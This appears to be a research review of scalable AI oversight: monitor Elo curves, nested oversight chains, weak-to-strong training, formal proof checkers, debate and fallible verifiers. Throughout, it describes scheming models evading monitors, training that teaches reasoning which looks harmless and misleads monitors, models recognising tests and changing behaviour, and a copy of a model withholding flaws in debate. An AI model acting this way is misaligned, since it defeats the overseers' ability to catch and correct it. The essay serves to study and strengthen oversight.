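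No experiment has yet varied the number of monitors and their ability together. Such an experiment would test groups of one, four and sixteen monitors, at several levels of ability, against the same untrusted model at the same false-alarm rate. Until someone runs it, any estimate of how many extra monitors make up for lower ability has to combine one study's measure of how quickly oversight weakens with another's measure of how correlated monitors' errors are.

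### When overseers lose sight of the model

The Elo curves assume that monitors always see the same things. The UK's AI Security Institute examined what would happen if they didn't. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) combines the institute's 25 expert interviews with a review of research and new analysis. The experts came from leading AI developers, government, charities and universities.

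The institute's main conclusion is that oversight depends on features of today's models that are likely to disappear unless developers act. Existing methods mostly work well now, but nobody has guaranteed that future models will keep those features. The institute found more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, each of them uncertain. If twenty such changes each had an independent 10% chance of happening, the chance of at least one would be 88%.

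According to Taylor's longer summary, a model's written reasoning is currently the most informative thing a monitor can read, but it is under significant pressure and might be lost. Methods that examine a model's internal activations are promising but not yet mature enough to replace it. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, and works when a harmful action plainly looks harmful. Pre-release tests are becoming less reliable because models increasingly recognise them and change their behaviour. New designs could store a model's memories in a form that people can't read, or let the model keep learning after release.

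Any of these changes would reduce the overseer's head start, even if neither model's general ability changed. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful actions when it can read the model's reasoning and 50% when it can't. Losing access to the reasoning would then lower its catch rate as much as a 380-point rise in the untrusted model's Elo would. This loss could come suddenly, with the release of a single new design, whereas the Elo curves suggest a gradual decline. It would also affect every monitor that relied on the reasoning, so adding more of them would help little.

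The institute's findings are informed judgements, not measurements. When it calls a problem "likely", it means a 55% to 75% chance that the problem will reach the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research. The ratings don't cover systems far more capable than people, where the gap would be largest. The experts also disagreed about some of the evidence developers rely on, including whether a model's behaviour in a staged temptation shows what it would really do, and whether a model trained to be honest would stay honest outside training.

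Taylor calls current oversight "Not great, not terrible" and thinks developers can usually catch models that deliberately do bad things. He thinks the general increase in models' abilities is the main problem, but that some of the more specific threats are easier to prevent.

Taylor and colleagues advise developers to leave the most informative and fragile signals out of training. If a developer trains a model until a monitor no longer flags its reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning that misleads every monitor that reads it. A signal left out of training can still provide an independent check if it doesn't fail for the same reasons. Taylor and colleagues also want researchers to find out which kinds of monitoring are likely to fail at the same time, since a company that lost two safeguards to one design change would have had less protection than it thought.

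## Can a chain of small steps bridge a large capability gap?

A monitor 500 Elo points behind the model it watches will usually lose to it, but the same monitor may do well against a model only 100 points ahead. Nested oversight is meant to take advantage of this. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that goes well, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next. The company still uses many models, but in sequence rather than side by side.

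Many AI developers support some version of this idea. Engels and colleagues note that most arguments for it had been qualitative, so they used the ratings from their four oversight games to estimate how often such a chain would work.

### Every step has to succeed

Their model divides the general gap into n equal steps and treats each step as a separate contest. If an overseer loses any of them, an untrusted model becomes the next overseer and the whole chain fails. The chance of success is therefore the product of the chances at each step. When overseers and their opponents gain equally from general ability (both slopes are 1), every step is equally hard:

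task gap at each step = (general gap / n) − overseer's head start

chance that the chain succeeds = (1 / (1 + 10^(task gap/400)))ⁿ

One of the examples in the paper by Engels and colleagues has a general gap of 500 points and a task gap of 300, which gives the overseer a head start of 200:

| Steps | Task gap at each step | Success at each step | Success of the whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15% | 15% |
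| 2 | 50 | 43% | 18% |
| 3 | −33 | 55% | 16% |
| 4 | −75 | 61% | 14% |

A chain of two steps works best, but it still fails more than 80% of the time. An overseer with a 200-point head start wins only 76% of the time, even against a model no more capable than itself. Smaller steps can't raise the chance of success at each step above 76%, and every step must succeed, so a long chain's overall chance of success is close to zero.

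### When more steps help

With the same general gap of 500 points, the overseer's head start makes far more difference than the number of steps:

| Head start | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 4% | 2% | 1% |
| 200 | 15% | 18% | 16% | 14% |
| 400 | 36% | 49% | 50% | 47% |
| 800 | 85% | 92% | 93% | 92% |

Engels and colleagues prove that one step is best when the task favours neither the overseer nor the untrusted model. If x = 10^(general gap/400n), a single step succeeds with probability 1/(1 + xⁿ) and n steps succeed with probability 1/(1 + x)ⁿ. The second probability is smaller for n > 1 because (1 + x)ⁿ is larger than 1 + xⁿ. Their numerical results suggest that one step is also best when the task favours the untrusted model.

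A chain also helps only when the gap is fairly wide. With a 200-point head start, two steps beat one only if the general gap is more than about 370 points. Whatever the head start, the gap has to be more than about 240 points. The Arena gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and IBM's small Granite model is 222 points, so on these assumptions, having Granite oversee Gemini directly would work better than using a chain.

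Chains are most useful when the head start and the gap are both very large. The best number of steps is then about one for every 174 points of general gap, and the chance of failure grows roughly in proportion to the gap instead of exponentially. Suppose a company wants to hold the chance of failure to one in 10,000. The head start it needs is:

| General gap | One step | Best chain |
|---|---|---|
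| 500 | 2,100 | about 1,960 (3 steps) |
| 2,000 | 3,600 | about 2,200 (12 steps) |

A chain can therefore bridge a very large gap, but only on a task where an overseer would almost never lose to an equally capable model. None of the four games is close to meeting this condition.

### What the four games predict

For a general gap of 400 points, Engels and colleagues estimate that the best chain succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A Debate judge who picked a side at random would be right half the time, so 51.7% is only slightly better than chance. As the gap widens, the estimate for Debate settles near 50%, while success in the other games is close to zero beyond about 1,000 points.

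In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, the best number of steps rises with the capability gap because the overseers' advantage grows with each step. In Backdoor Code, the advantage shrinks with each step. Two steps are best for a middle range of gaps, but at wider gaps the later overseers no longer have an advantage, so one step is best again.

Engels and colleagues never ran a chain. They measured single contests and multiplied the results.

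### Testing the assumptions

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps are independent. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence between steps could make errors worse or better. If the same circumstances decide every step, the steps succeed or fail together, so the whole chain succeeds more often than the product of the rates. In the two-step example, perfectly correlated steps would both succeed 43% of the time instead of 18%. Correlated errors can therefore help a chain, even though they do great harm to a group of monitors.

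Errors can also carry over from one step to the next. Suppose the first step succeeds, but the model that passes is a slightly careless overseer, equivalent to one rated 100 points lower. The second step then succeeds 30% of the time instead of 43%, and the whole chain succeeds 13% of the time, which is worse than skipping the intermediate model.

The assumption about trust is harder to defend. When an overseer wins at Backdoor Code, it has shown that the other model is working against its makers, which is not a reason to let that model oversee the next one. The company would have to retrain or replace the model and then show that the new version was safe. A company can trust weak models if they fail tests of their ability to scheme, but models higher up the chain might pass those tests, so trust in them would depend entirely on the earlier steps.

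The estimates also assume that every new model is working against its makers. If only some are, extra steps can raise the chance of failure because each intermediate model might also be scheming. If each model in the worked example has an independent 10% chance of scheming, one step fails 8.5% of the time and two steps fail 11% of the time. If the models share a training method that makes either all of them scheme or none, two steps remain slightly better than one.

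Finally, the model assumes that nobody notices when an overseer loses, so a failed step is never repeated. A separate check, such as an outside audit before the company promotes an AI to overseer, could reveal some of these failures. If audits caught half of them and the company repeated the step each time, the two-step chain would succeed 36% of the time instead of 18%. If audits caught 90%, it would succeed 78% of the time.

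A company would also have to repeat the whole exercise for later generations of models, so the risk of failure would accumulate. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring safety by a "control half-life", the time until the chance of still being in control falls to one half. The chain with an 800-point head start succeeds 93% of the time, but a company that relied on nine such chains would have about an even chance of at least one failure.

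### Several overseers at each step

A company could also use several monitors at each step. If any one flag is enough and false alarms are ignored, the worked example becomes:

| Steps | One monitor per step | Four independent monitors per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 48% |
| 2 | 18% | 80% |
| 4 | 14% | 91% |
| 8 | 5% | 93% |

Using a group of models at each step of a chain works much better than using a group or a chain alone. The chain makes each step easy enough for a small group to have a good chance of succeeding, and the group makes each step reliable enough to keep the chance that every step succeeds from falling too low. A small group needs to be enough because correlated errors may limit a group of any size to the value of about four independent models.

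Getting four independent monitors for each step would be difficult. After the first step, the overseers are models that the company has only just checked. Four copies of one model would not be independent, so the company would need to have four separately developed models at every level and check them all.

### Training a strong model on a weaker one's labels

Catching a bad model does not produce a good one, so a chain also needs a way for each model to train the next. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the finding that a strong model trained on a weaker model's answers can end up better than its teacher. Burns and colleagues set the pattern for this research in 2023. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes their method in three steps:

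1. Train a small model on correct answers. This is the weak teacher.
2. Train a large model on the weak teacher's answers, mistakes included.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct answers, to show how well it could have done.

They then calculated how much of the gap the second model had closed:

share of gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (score with correct answers − teacher's score)

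This measure can overstate how well the method works, because a strong model may be far ahead of its teacher before training on the teacher's answers. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a large Qwen model on answers from a much smaller one, which got 52.6% of multiple-choice questions right. The large model's score rose from 79.4% to 86.0%, compared with 87.0% when it trained on correct answers. By the 2023 formula, it recovered 97% of the gap, but it would have recovered 78% without this training.

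Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore count only the improvement over the untrained student. On that measure, the same student recovered 87%, while a 13-billion-parameter OLMo model recovered 12%, compared with 83% under the 2023 formula.

They also tried two ways of choosing which weak answers to use. One keeps only the questions on which two weak teachers agree. The other is a "trust function", a small network that reads a single teacher's internal activations and predicts whether its answer is right. The table shows the share of the possible improvement that each student recovered:

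| Student | Random selection of answers | Two teachers agree | Trust function |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 48% | 67% | 99% |
| OLMo, 13 billion | 12% | 39% | 96% |
| Qwen, 4 billion | 76% | 61% | 93% |
| Qwen, 8 billion | 82% | 71% | 96% |
| Qwen, 14 billion | 87% | 75% | 101% |

A second teacher helped the OLMo students but made these Qwen students worse, possibly because two weak teachers agree mostly on easy questions, from which a capable student has little to learn. The teachers may also agree on wrong answers. Knowing when one teacher was right helped much more than adding a second.

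The same approach worked in mathematics with a very weak teacher, which solved only about 4% of problems from AIME, an American school competition. Its student solved 18.9% beforehand and 26.6% after training on the teacher's most trustworthy answers to other problems, compared with 27.4% after training on correct answers.

Uzunoğlu and colleagues then built a chain in which each trained student became the next teacher. The gains compounded, and as students grew larger, the chain did better than training them directly on the weakest model's answers. In the model of Engels and colleagues, by contrast, every step lowers the chance of success. The results differ because an honest student can correct some of its teacher's mistakes, so one bad answer doesn't ruin the chain.

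These results show that weak models can pass on skills, but not that they can make a stronger model trustworthy, because a scheming student could learn just as well and still act against its makers later. The trust function also has to be trained on correct answers from a similar task. It works on new sets of questions in the same format, but gets worse when the format changes, for example from multiple choice to chess puzzles. A company trying to oversee work that no trusted model understands may not have a similar enough task.

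### Several weak teachers

Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, found that ordinary weak-to-strong training often left the strong model worse than its weak teachers when it faced unfamiliar material. Their method learns how much weight to give each teacher while it trains the student, and it gave more weight to the more accurate teachers. It beat the alternatives by more than 30% on unfamiliar material.

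Accuracy isn't always the right basis for those weights, though, because a student doesn't copy teacher errors that it can't represent. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives an example with two cases in which the weak teachers have the same average squared error of 5. The student's error is 3 when it can't learn the teachers' largest mistakes and 6 when it can. A teacher with large errors that the student can't learn may therefore be more useful than one with small errors that the student copies.

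Li and Cai also prove that comparing the teachers' answers isn't enough to determine which ones to rely on. They construct two situations in which each teacher gives the same answers, but the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and the reverse in the other. Because the answers are the same, the two situations can't be distinguished with any amount of unlabelled data. Disagreements between teachers show how their errors differ but not which errors they share, so adding teachers doesn't expose an error that all of them make.

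A few correct answers can be enough to choose among teachers. With m teachers, the choice depends on at most m − 1 unknown quantities, however complex the student is, so a company with ten teachers needs to estimate no more than nine. Li and Cai's proofs cover students that learn linearly, which fully retrained language models do not, so the exact counts may not apply to them. It is still sensible to spend part of the budget on answers that someone has verified.

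Collecting more weak answers does not make up for a lack of verified ones. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves, within its own statistical framework, that training a model on biased weak answers does not bring it to the right answer even with unlimited data. Burns and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by rewarding the strong model for confidence in its own predictions. That is reasonable if the strong model is honest, but with an untrusted model it would weaken the only supervision the company has.

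### Proposals to keep the steps small

A chain can work only if developers check each new model before moving on to the next. Several proposals from late 2026 would slow development enough to allow these checks, although none prescribes nested oversight.

Amodei rejects a general pause but wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help to build better ones. In a passage that Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Amodei proposes that developers wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified government agency could make the wait much longer.

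Anthropic has set itself a wait of only 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait, and that even a short delay stops a new model from immediately starting work on its successor.

A wait gives a company time to check a model, but it doesn't limit how much more capable that model is. It also slows progress less than it may seem to, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimated the effect using a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. Lifland, who works there, made separate estimates for different milestones:

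| Length of wait | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | about 2 weeks |
| 60 days (Lifland: 60 to 90) | 126 days | about 2 months |

Lifland calls his estimates highly uncertain. He also generously assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater" capabilities. A developer could avoid the wait by making many improvements that each fall below that threshold. Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposal would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei had earlier said could greatly reduce the risk.

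OpenAI's proposal is closer to a limit on the size of each step. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each one (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI hasn't said where that limit should be, who would enforce it, or what would happen to a developer that broke it.

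OpenAI suggests using perplexity as a yardstick. It measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first stage of its training, and lower perplexity means better predictions. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four problems with this measure that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged: it is hard to compare between companies, it is a poor guide to what a model can do, it misses progress made after pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen and colleagues add that a developer could cheat, since a model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. They think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development.

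Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls pretraining loss, the quantity behind perplexity, an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The largest is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks such as writing code. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports the figures he used, which compare OpenAI's models by Anthropic's internal score of overall capability:

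| Comparison | Pretraining loss | Capability scores |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | Almost the same | 127 and 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 and o3 | Lower for GPT-4.5 | 137 and 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. GPT-4o and o1 would also have counted as the same model, so a developer could have moved from one to the other, a step of 15.5 points, with no apparent change in loss.

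Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would respond. They could change their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as strong, with almost no downside. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that don't do what people intend. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

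Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after all its training, how much it speeds up AI research, and how well it can evade monitoring. Evasion is the most relevant to a chain because it is close to what Engels and colleagues measure with their separate rating for evading oversight. Two models with the same general capability could have very different evasion ratings, and the size of a safe step depends on how that rating compares with the monitors' own. Evasion is also the hardest of the three to measure, since a model that can evade monitoring may be able to hide how skilled it is.

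## When can a weak checker verify work it could not have produced?

A Sudoku puzzle can take an hour to solve, but anyone can check a finished grid in a minute by looking for repeated digits. A repeated digit is as easy to spot in an expert's grid as in a beginner's, so being good at Sudoku doesn't help anyone pass off a wrong solution. If a company could give an untrusted model only work of this kind, the capability gap wouldn't matter and one weak monitor would be enough.

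Problems like this, whose solutions a computer can check quickly, belong to a class computer scientists call NP. Checking a solution can quickly confirm that a puzzle has one, but showing that it has none may require ruling out an enormous number of grids. A model's claim that its program is harmless is hard to check for a similar reason, because it covers every input the program might receive, and harmless runs on some inputs don't prove that the next run will be harmless. An accusation of harm can be much easier to check, since the accuser may be able to run the program on an input that triggers the harm.

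### Proof checkers

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many cases in a finite number of steps. Lean is a programming language in which people and AI models write statements and proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules, then accepts or rejects the proof. Nobody therefore has to trust the model that wrote the proof (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

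The kernel is a sound checker, meaning it never accepts a wrong answer, no matter how capable the answer's author is. It can't find proofs itself and doesn't need to. Running a second copy would add nothing, since the first already rejects every invalid proof. An independently written kernel could help a little, because it might expose a programming mistake in the first one.

Formal proof checking can verify a result that experts don't yet understand, as it did with OpenAI's proof of the unique games conjecture, published in October 2026. The conjecture says roughly that a problem in which many constraints must hold at once can be extremely hard even when a poor approximation is enough (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026). The day after the release, the theoretical computer scientist Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that apparently no human had yet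 understood this proof or almost any of the other 371 results that OpenAI released with it. His wife, Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, so mathematicians knew it was correct before they understood it.

A weak checker can also verify very long work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes a computer-checked proof of the theorem that Claude wrote in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, which would take a person about nine years of full-time work to read at one line every five seconds.

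This trust comes from the checker, so it doesn't extend to the model's other work. The October results all came from the same unreleased model. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of those results, marks which ones have a Lean proof and repeats OpenAI's warning that some of the others "could have issues".

A sound checker may still reject a lot of good work. It rejects a true claim if nobody has found a proof, and most of what a company wants from an AI agent, such as a business plan or a reply to a customer, has no formal proof. In monitoring terms, its catch rate is perfect, but its false-alarm rate could be close to 100% outside a few fields.

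### What a proof leaves unchecked

Lean's kernel can't check whether the formal statement is the one people meant. SiliconANGLE notes that a mathematician still has to confirm that each statement matches the open problem, and judge whether the result matters. The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check because it fits on one line: no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. Anthropic showed the proof to the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who confirmed that it assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics. The unique games conjecture takes several layers of definitions to state, and if any of them contained a mistake, a valid proof would prove something else.

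People can also overstate what was proved, and Lean can't check how they describe a result to the press. When OpenAI announced in September that its model had shown that the Navier-Stokes equations for fluid motion can break down, Scientific American wrote that the Lean certificate "all but guarantees its correctness". That is a fair judgement of the proof, but according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, the published version narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not.

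Comparing a statement with its intended meaning is still far less work than checking the whole proof. But readers can get this comparison wrong, so adding more readers could again help, as long as they don't all misread the statement in the same way.

The problem is clearer in software, because programs rarely come with a precise statement of what they should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, the kind of work that used to take experts years. The statements to prove came from existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to check for crashes. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describes how the project turned each test into a formal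 claim that the program won't crash on any input of up to 64 megabytes, which are far too many inputs for any computer to try one by one. The proofs run to about 180 million lines of Rocq, a language similar to Lean, or roughly 33 lines per machine instruction. While writing them, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that the fuzz tests had missed.

The proofs cover errors in how the programs use memory on RISC-V processors. A program without such errors can still send a customer's files to the wrong person. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers logic bugs like this one, in which software breaks the implicit rules for how it should behave. Automated tools rarely detect them because they don't cause crashes. Anthropic tried four ways of using language models to find them, and the simplest worked best. But a language model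 used this way is again a fallible monitor, subject to correlated errors and false alarms.

A proof can also describe the wrong program. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) discusses an Anthropic engineer who asked Claude to write a formal version of a software package and got 16 sets of fixes from a couple of short prompts. Tolmach and Klaus think this is an excellent way to find bugs, but it doesn't show that the code is correct, because the proofs apply to the formal version and its assumptions. They argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, choosing what to prove becomes the hard part. They work for a company that sells verification services, so they have an interest in this claim, but the logic-bug work supports it. The proofs for the 123 libraries avoid part of this problem by starting from the compiled code.

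To contain an untrusted model, a company could accept its code only with a proof that, for example, the code never opens a network connection. The model couldn't argue or trick its way past that rule, however capable it was. Containment would then depend on whether the company's rules covered the harm the model could do, and a much more capable model may know of harms that nobody thought to list.

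### Questioning an unlimited prover

A checker that can ask questions can verify more than one that only reads. Suppose a colour-blind man has two balls that look identical to him, and a friend says they are different colours. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks his friend whether he swapped them. A friend who can see a difference will always be right. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and has about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. So after 20 correct answers, the colour-blind man can be almost certain that the balls differ, even though he can't see the difference himself.

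In an interactive proof, a verifier of limited ability questions a prover of unlimited ability. The proof's security comes from the verifier's coin tosses, which the prover cannot predict, however intelligent it is.

The same idea works on ordinary calculations. To check a claim that two large tables of numbers, A and B, multiply to give a third, C, a verifier can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and test whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. If C is wrong, each test exposes the error at least half the time. For tables with 10,000 rows and columns, the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications. Twenty tests take at most six billion and leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong answer.

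Repetition is powerful here because each test uses a fresh coin toss, so twenty tests are fully independent. Twenty language models that read the same record may provide only as much evidence as two or three independent monitors. One weak verifier that chooses its questions at random can therefore be more reliable than any number of weak monitors with correlated errors.

In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that this method lets a verifier with a modest amount of computing time check any claim that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, even if settling it would take an astronomically long time. One such claim is that a player in a game like chess can force a win within a set number of moves, whatever the opponent plays.

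However, the theorem needs a precisely stated claim, just as Lean does, and its prover may need far more computing power than any real AI system has. A greater limitation is that a person who asks a chatbot for advice isn't running a protocol of this kind. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer, and notes that the existing guarantees against dishonest provers give the human a different role. This is true of both the theory of debate and a 2026 analysis of single-prover methods by Chen and colleagues.

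### Setting two strong models against each other

Debate, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, lets a weak judge use one strong model against another. Ideally, each debater points to where the other went wrong, so the judge never has to follow the whole argument. One of Engels and colleagues' oversight games uses this format.

The judge can settle a dispute over a long calculation by doing only one step of it, provided that one of the debaters is honest and able to do the calculation. Suppose two models disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. The judge asks both for the intermediate result after step 500,000. If they agree on it, the disagreement must arise in the second half, and if they differ, it must arise in the first. The judge keeps halving the range in this way, and after 20 rounds only one step is left to check.

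Arguments about the real world don't divide up so neatly. A dishonest debater can make a long argument containing a mistake that nobody can locate, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but be unable to say which step is wrong. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) recounts that Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved guarantees in 2024 for "doubly-efficient" debate, which limits the work that the judge and the honest debater have to do. In 2025 they worked out conditions under which debates that break a question into smaller ones stay reliable despite obfuscated arguments. These conditions apply to the problem being debated, so a company would have to know that its own work met them.

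The best-known experiments comparing debate with consultancy are from Michael and colleagues in 2023, who used human judges, and from Khan and colleagues and Kenton and colleagues in 2024. The models they tested are now old. In consultancy, a single consultant argues for an answer and the judge questions it. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time, judges were less accurate than they were with debate. When the consultants were human, many of the judges' mistakes arose because the consultant kept relevant evidence from them.

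Beating consultancy is a low bar, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). A judge who always believed the consultant would be right only half the time, whereas in a debate someone always defends the right answer. They wanted debate to do clearly better than a judge who answered alone without reading the source article, and ideally as well as a judge who had read it, but it did neither. They found some evidence that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more capable.

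Containment usually takes the form of consultancy, though, since one untrusted model does the work and explains it. The experiments therefore give a company some reason to add an opponent, but choosing one is hard. A second copy of the untrusted model would be capable enough to find the flaws, but if one copy is scheming, the other probably is too and may withhold them. A trusted model would report any flaws it found, but it is weaker and might miss them.

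More recent experiments don't clearly favor debate either. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, the weakest judges did better when the strong models cooperated than when they debated. The theory behind debate assumes the judge can check at least a single step correctly, which the weakest models may be unable to do.

### Checkers that make mistakes

Most checks in daily use are unsound. For example, programmers test code on a few chosen inputs, and a faulty program can pass every test. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined how unsound checks affect a popular way of getting more out of a weak model, which is to generate answers until one passes a check. If the checker were sound, the model could eventually solve any problem it had some chance of solving, but unit tests and language-model judges accept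 some wrong answers.

Suppose each answer is right with probability p, the checker accepts every right answer, and it accepts a wrong one with probability f. Then

chance that an accepted answer is right = p / (p + (1 − p)f)

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it likelier that something will pass, but they don't make the thing that passes any more likely to be right:

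| Chance that one answer is right | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 100% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% | 100% |

A weak model that is right 10% of the time can therefore never exceed 53% accuracy with the least reliable of these checkers. A model that is right 60% of the time on its first attempt beats that without a checker. The rows can also represent easy and hard problems given to the same model. On a hard problem, the first answer to pass an unreliable check is usually wrong, so retrying until an answer passes does the most harm on the problems where the model most needs help.

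The value of f, which the table treats as a property of the checker, also depends on which model produces the answers. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that stronger models' wrong answers pass a fixed check more often than weaker models' wrong answers do. Suppose a company's old model was wrong 40% of the time and the check passed 5% of those wrong answers. Then 2% of all its answers were undetected mistakes. If a new model is wrong only 20% of the time but 15% of its wrong answers pass, undetected mistakes rise to 3%, even though the model is better and the check is the same. The paper recommends remeasuring a checker's error rates whenever the model behind the answers changes. For containment, that means retesting the monitors against every new untrusted model. A model trying to get bad work accepted would presumably raise f further than one making honest mistakes.

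Adding more fallible judges can help or hurt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* also found that asking more judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass when they share blind spots, as the theory of majority voting predicts. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) gives a more encouraging result. Its method, Weaver, scores each answer with many weak verifiers, estimates how accurate each verifier is, and gives the better ones more weight. The curves that the paper fits to its results, for answers from a model with 8 billion parameters, imply the following accuracy on two sets of exam questions:

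| How the final answer is chosen | College-level questions | Harder set (MMLU-Pro) |
|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 64% | 48% |
| Most common of 100 answers | 72% | 58% |
| Weaver's choice from 100 answers | 84% | 69% |

For 98% of the college questions, at least one of the 100 answers was right, so a perfect checker would have scored 98%. Weaver closed nearly half the gap between that score and the score from picking the most common answer. The 98% overstates how many questions were actually solved, because the questions are multiple-choice and 100 attempts include many guesses.

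Most of the gain seems to come from having verifiers at all. On MMLU-Pro, an unweighted combination of the verifiers reaches 68% at 100 answers, one point below Weaver. Accuracy also levels off as the number of answers grows. On the college questions, Weaver's limit with unlimited answers is 84.5%, so going beyond 100 answers would gain almost nothing.

That makes weak verifiers useful for improving a weak model's answers, where moving from 64% to 84% is a big gain. Containment needs error rates well below 1%, and these figures give no evidence that combining verifiers of this quality would achieve that.

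### Work that is hard to check

AI safety research is an example of work with no reliable check, and companies increasingly want AI to do it. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models can tell a better research proposal from a worse one. They used Claude Opus 4.6 to write proposals and asked experienced safety researchers to score them from 1 to 5. Four researchers rated each group of proposals, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

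Researchers also found this hard. Their estimated agreement was only 53% before the discussions. It rose to 68% afterwards, counting only judgements in which a researcher reported strong confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. Estimated agreement on the remaining 92 pairs was 77%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

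The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts' preferences on 60% of the pairs. Random guessing would give 50%, and the margin of error is about ten points either way, so almost every model tested was statistically hard to distinguish from random guessing. These were also the pairs on which people agreed most, so a model that had to judge every proposal would probably do worse.

General improvements in models haven't clearly raised scores on this test. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models at other kinds of work. The test has too few pairs to rank the models reliably, but the scores don't show the steady improvement seen on problems with checkable answers.

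The test may understate what models can do. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs of proposals that answered different questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how directly each one answered it. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong estimated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 used very little computing and couldn't search the web. More effort might raise both the researchers' score and Fable 5's, but nobody knows which would rise more.

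A panel of models is unlikely to match the human figure. A majority vote of eleven independent judges, each as good as Fable 5, would come close, but real models' errors overlap so much that a panel may be only as accurate as about three such judges, whose majority would be right 65% of the time. If each judge is right only 50% of the time, voting doesn't improve accuracy, however many judges there are.

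Carrying out both proposals and comparing the results would replace some of this judgement with evidence, but it would take far more resources. This works for a proposal to make a model faster, because anyone can time the result. It works less well for safety research. Baig and colleagues point out that such research often involves forecasting the risks of AI systems that don't exist yet, or working out whether a model is being deceptive. A weak judge would still have to decide whether the experiment had measured the right thing.
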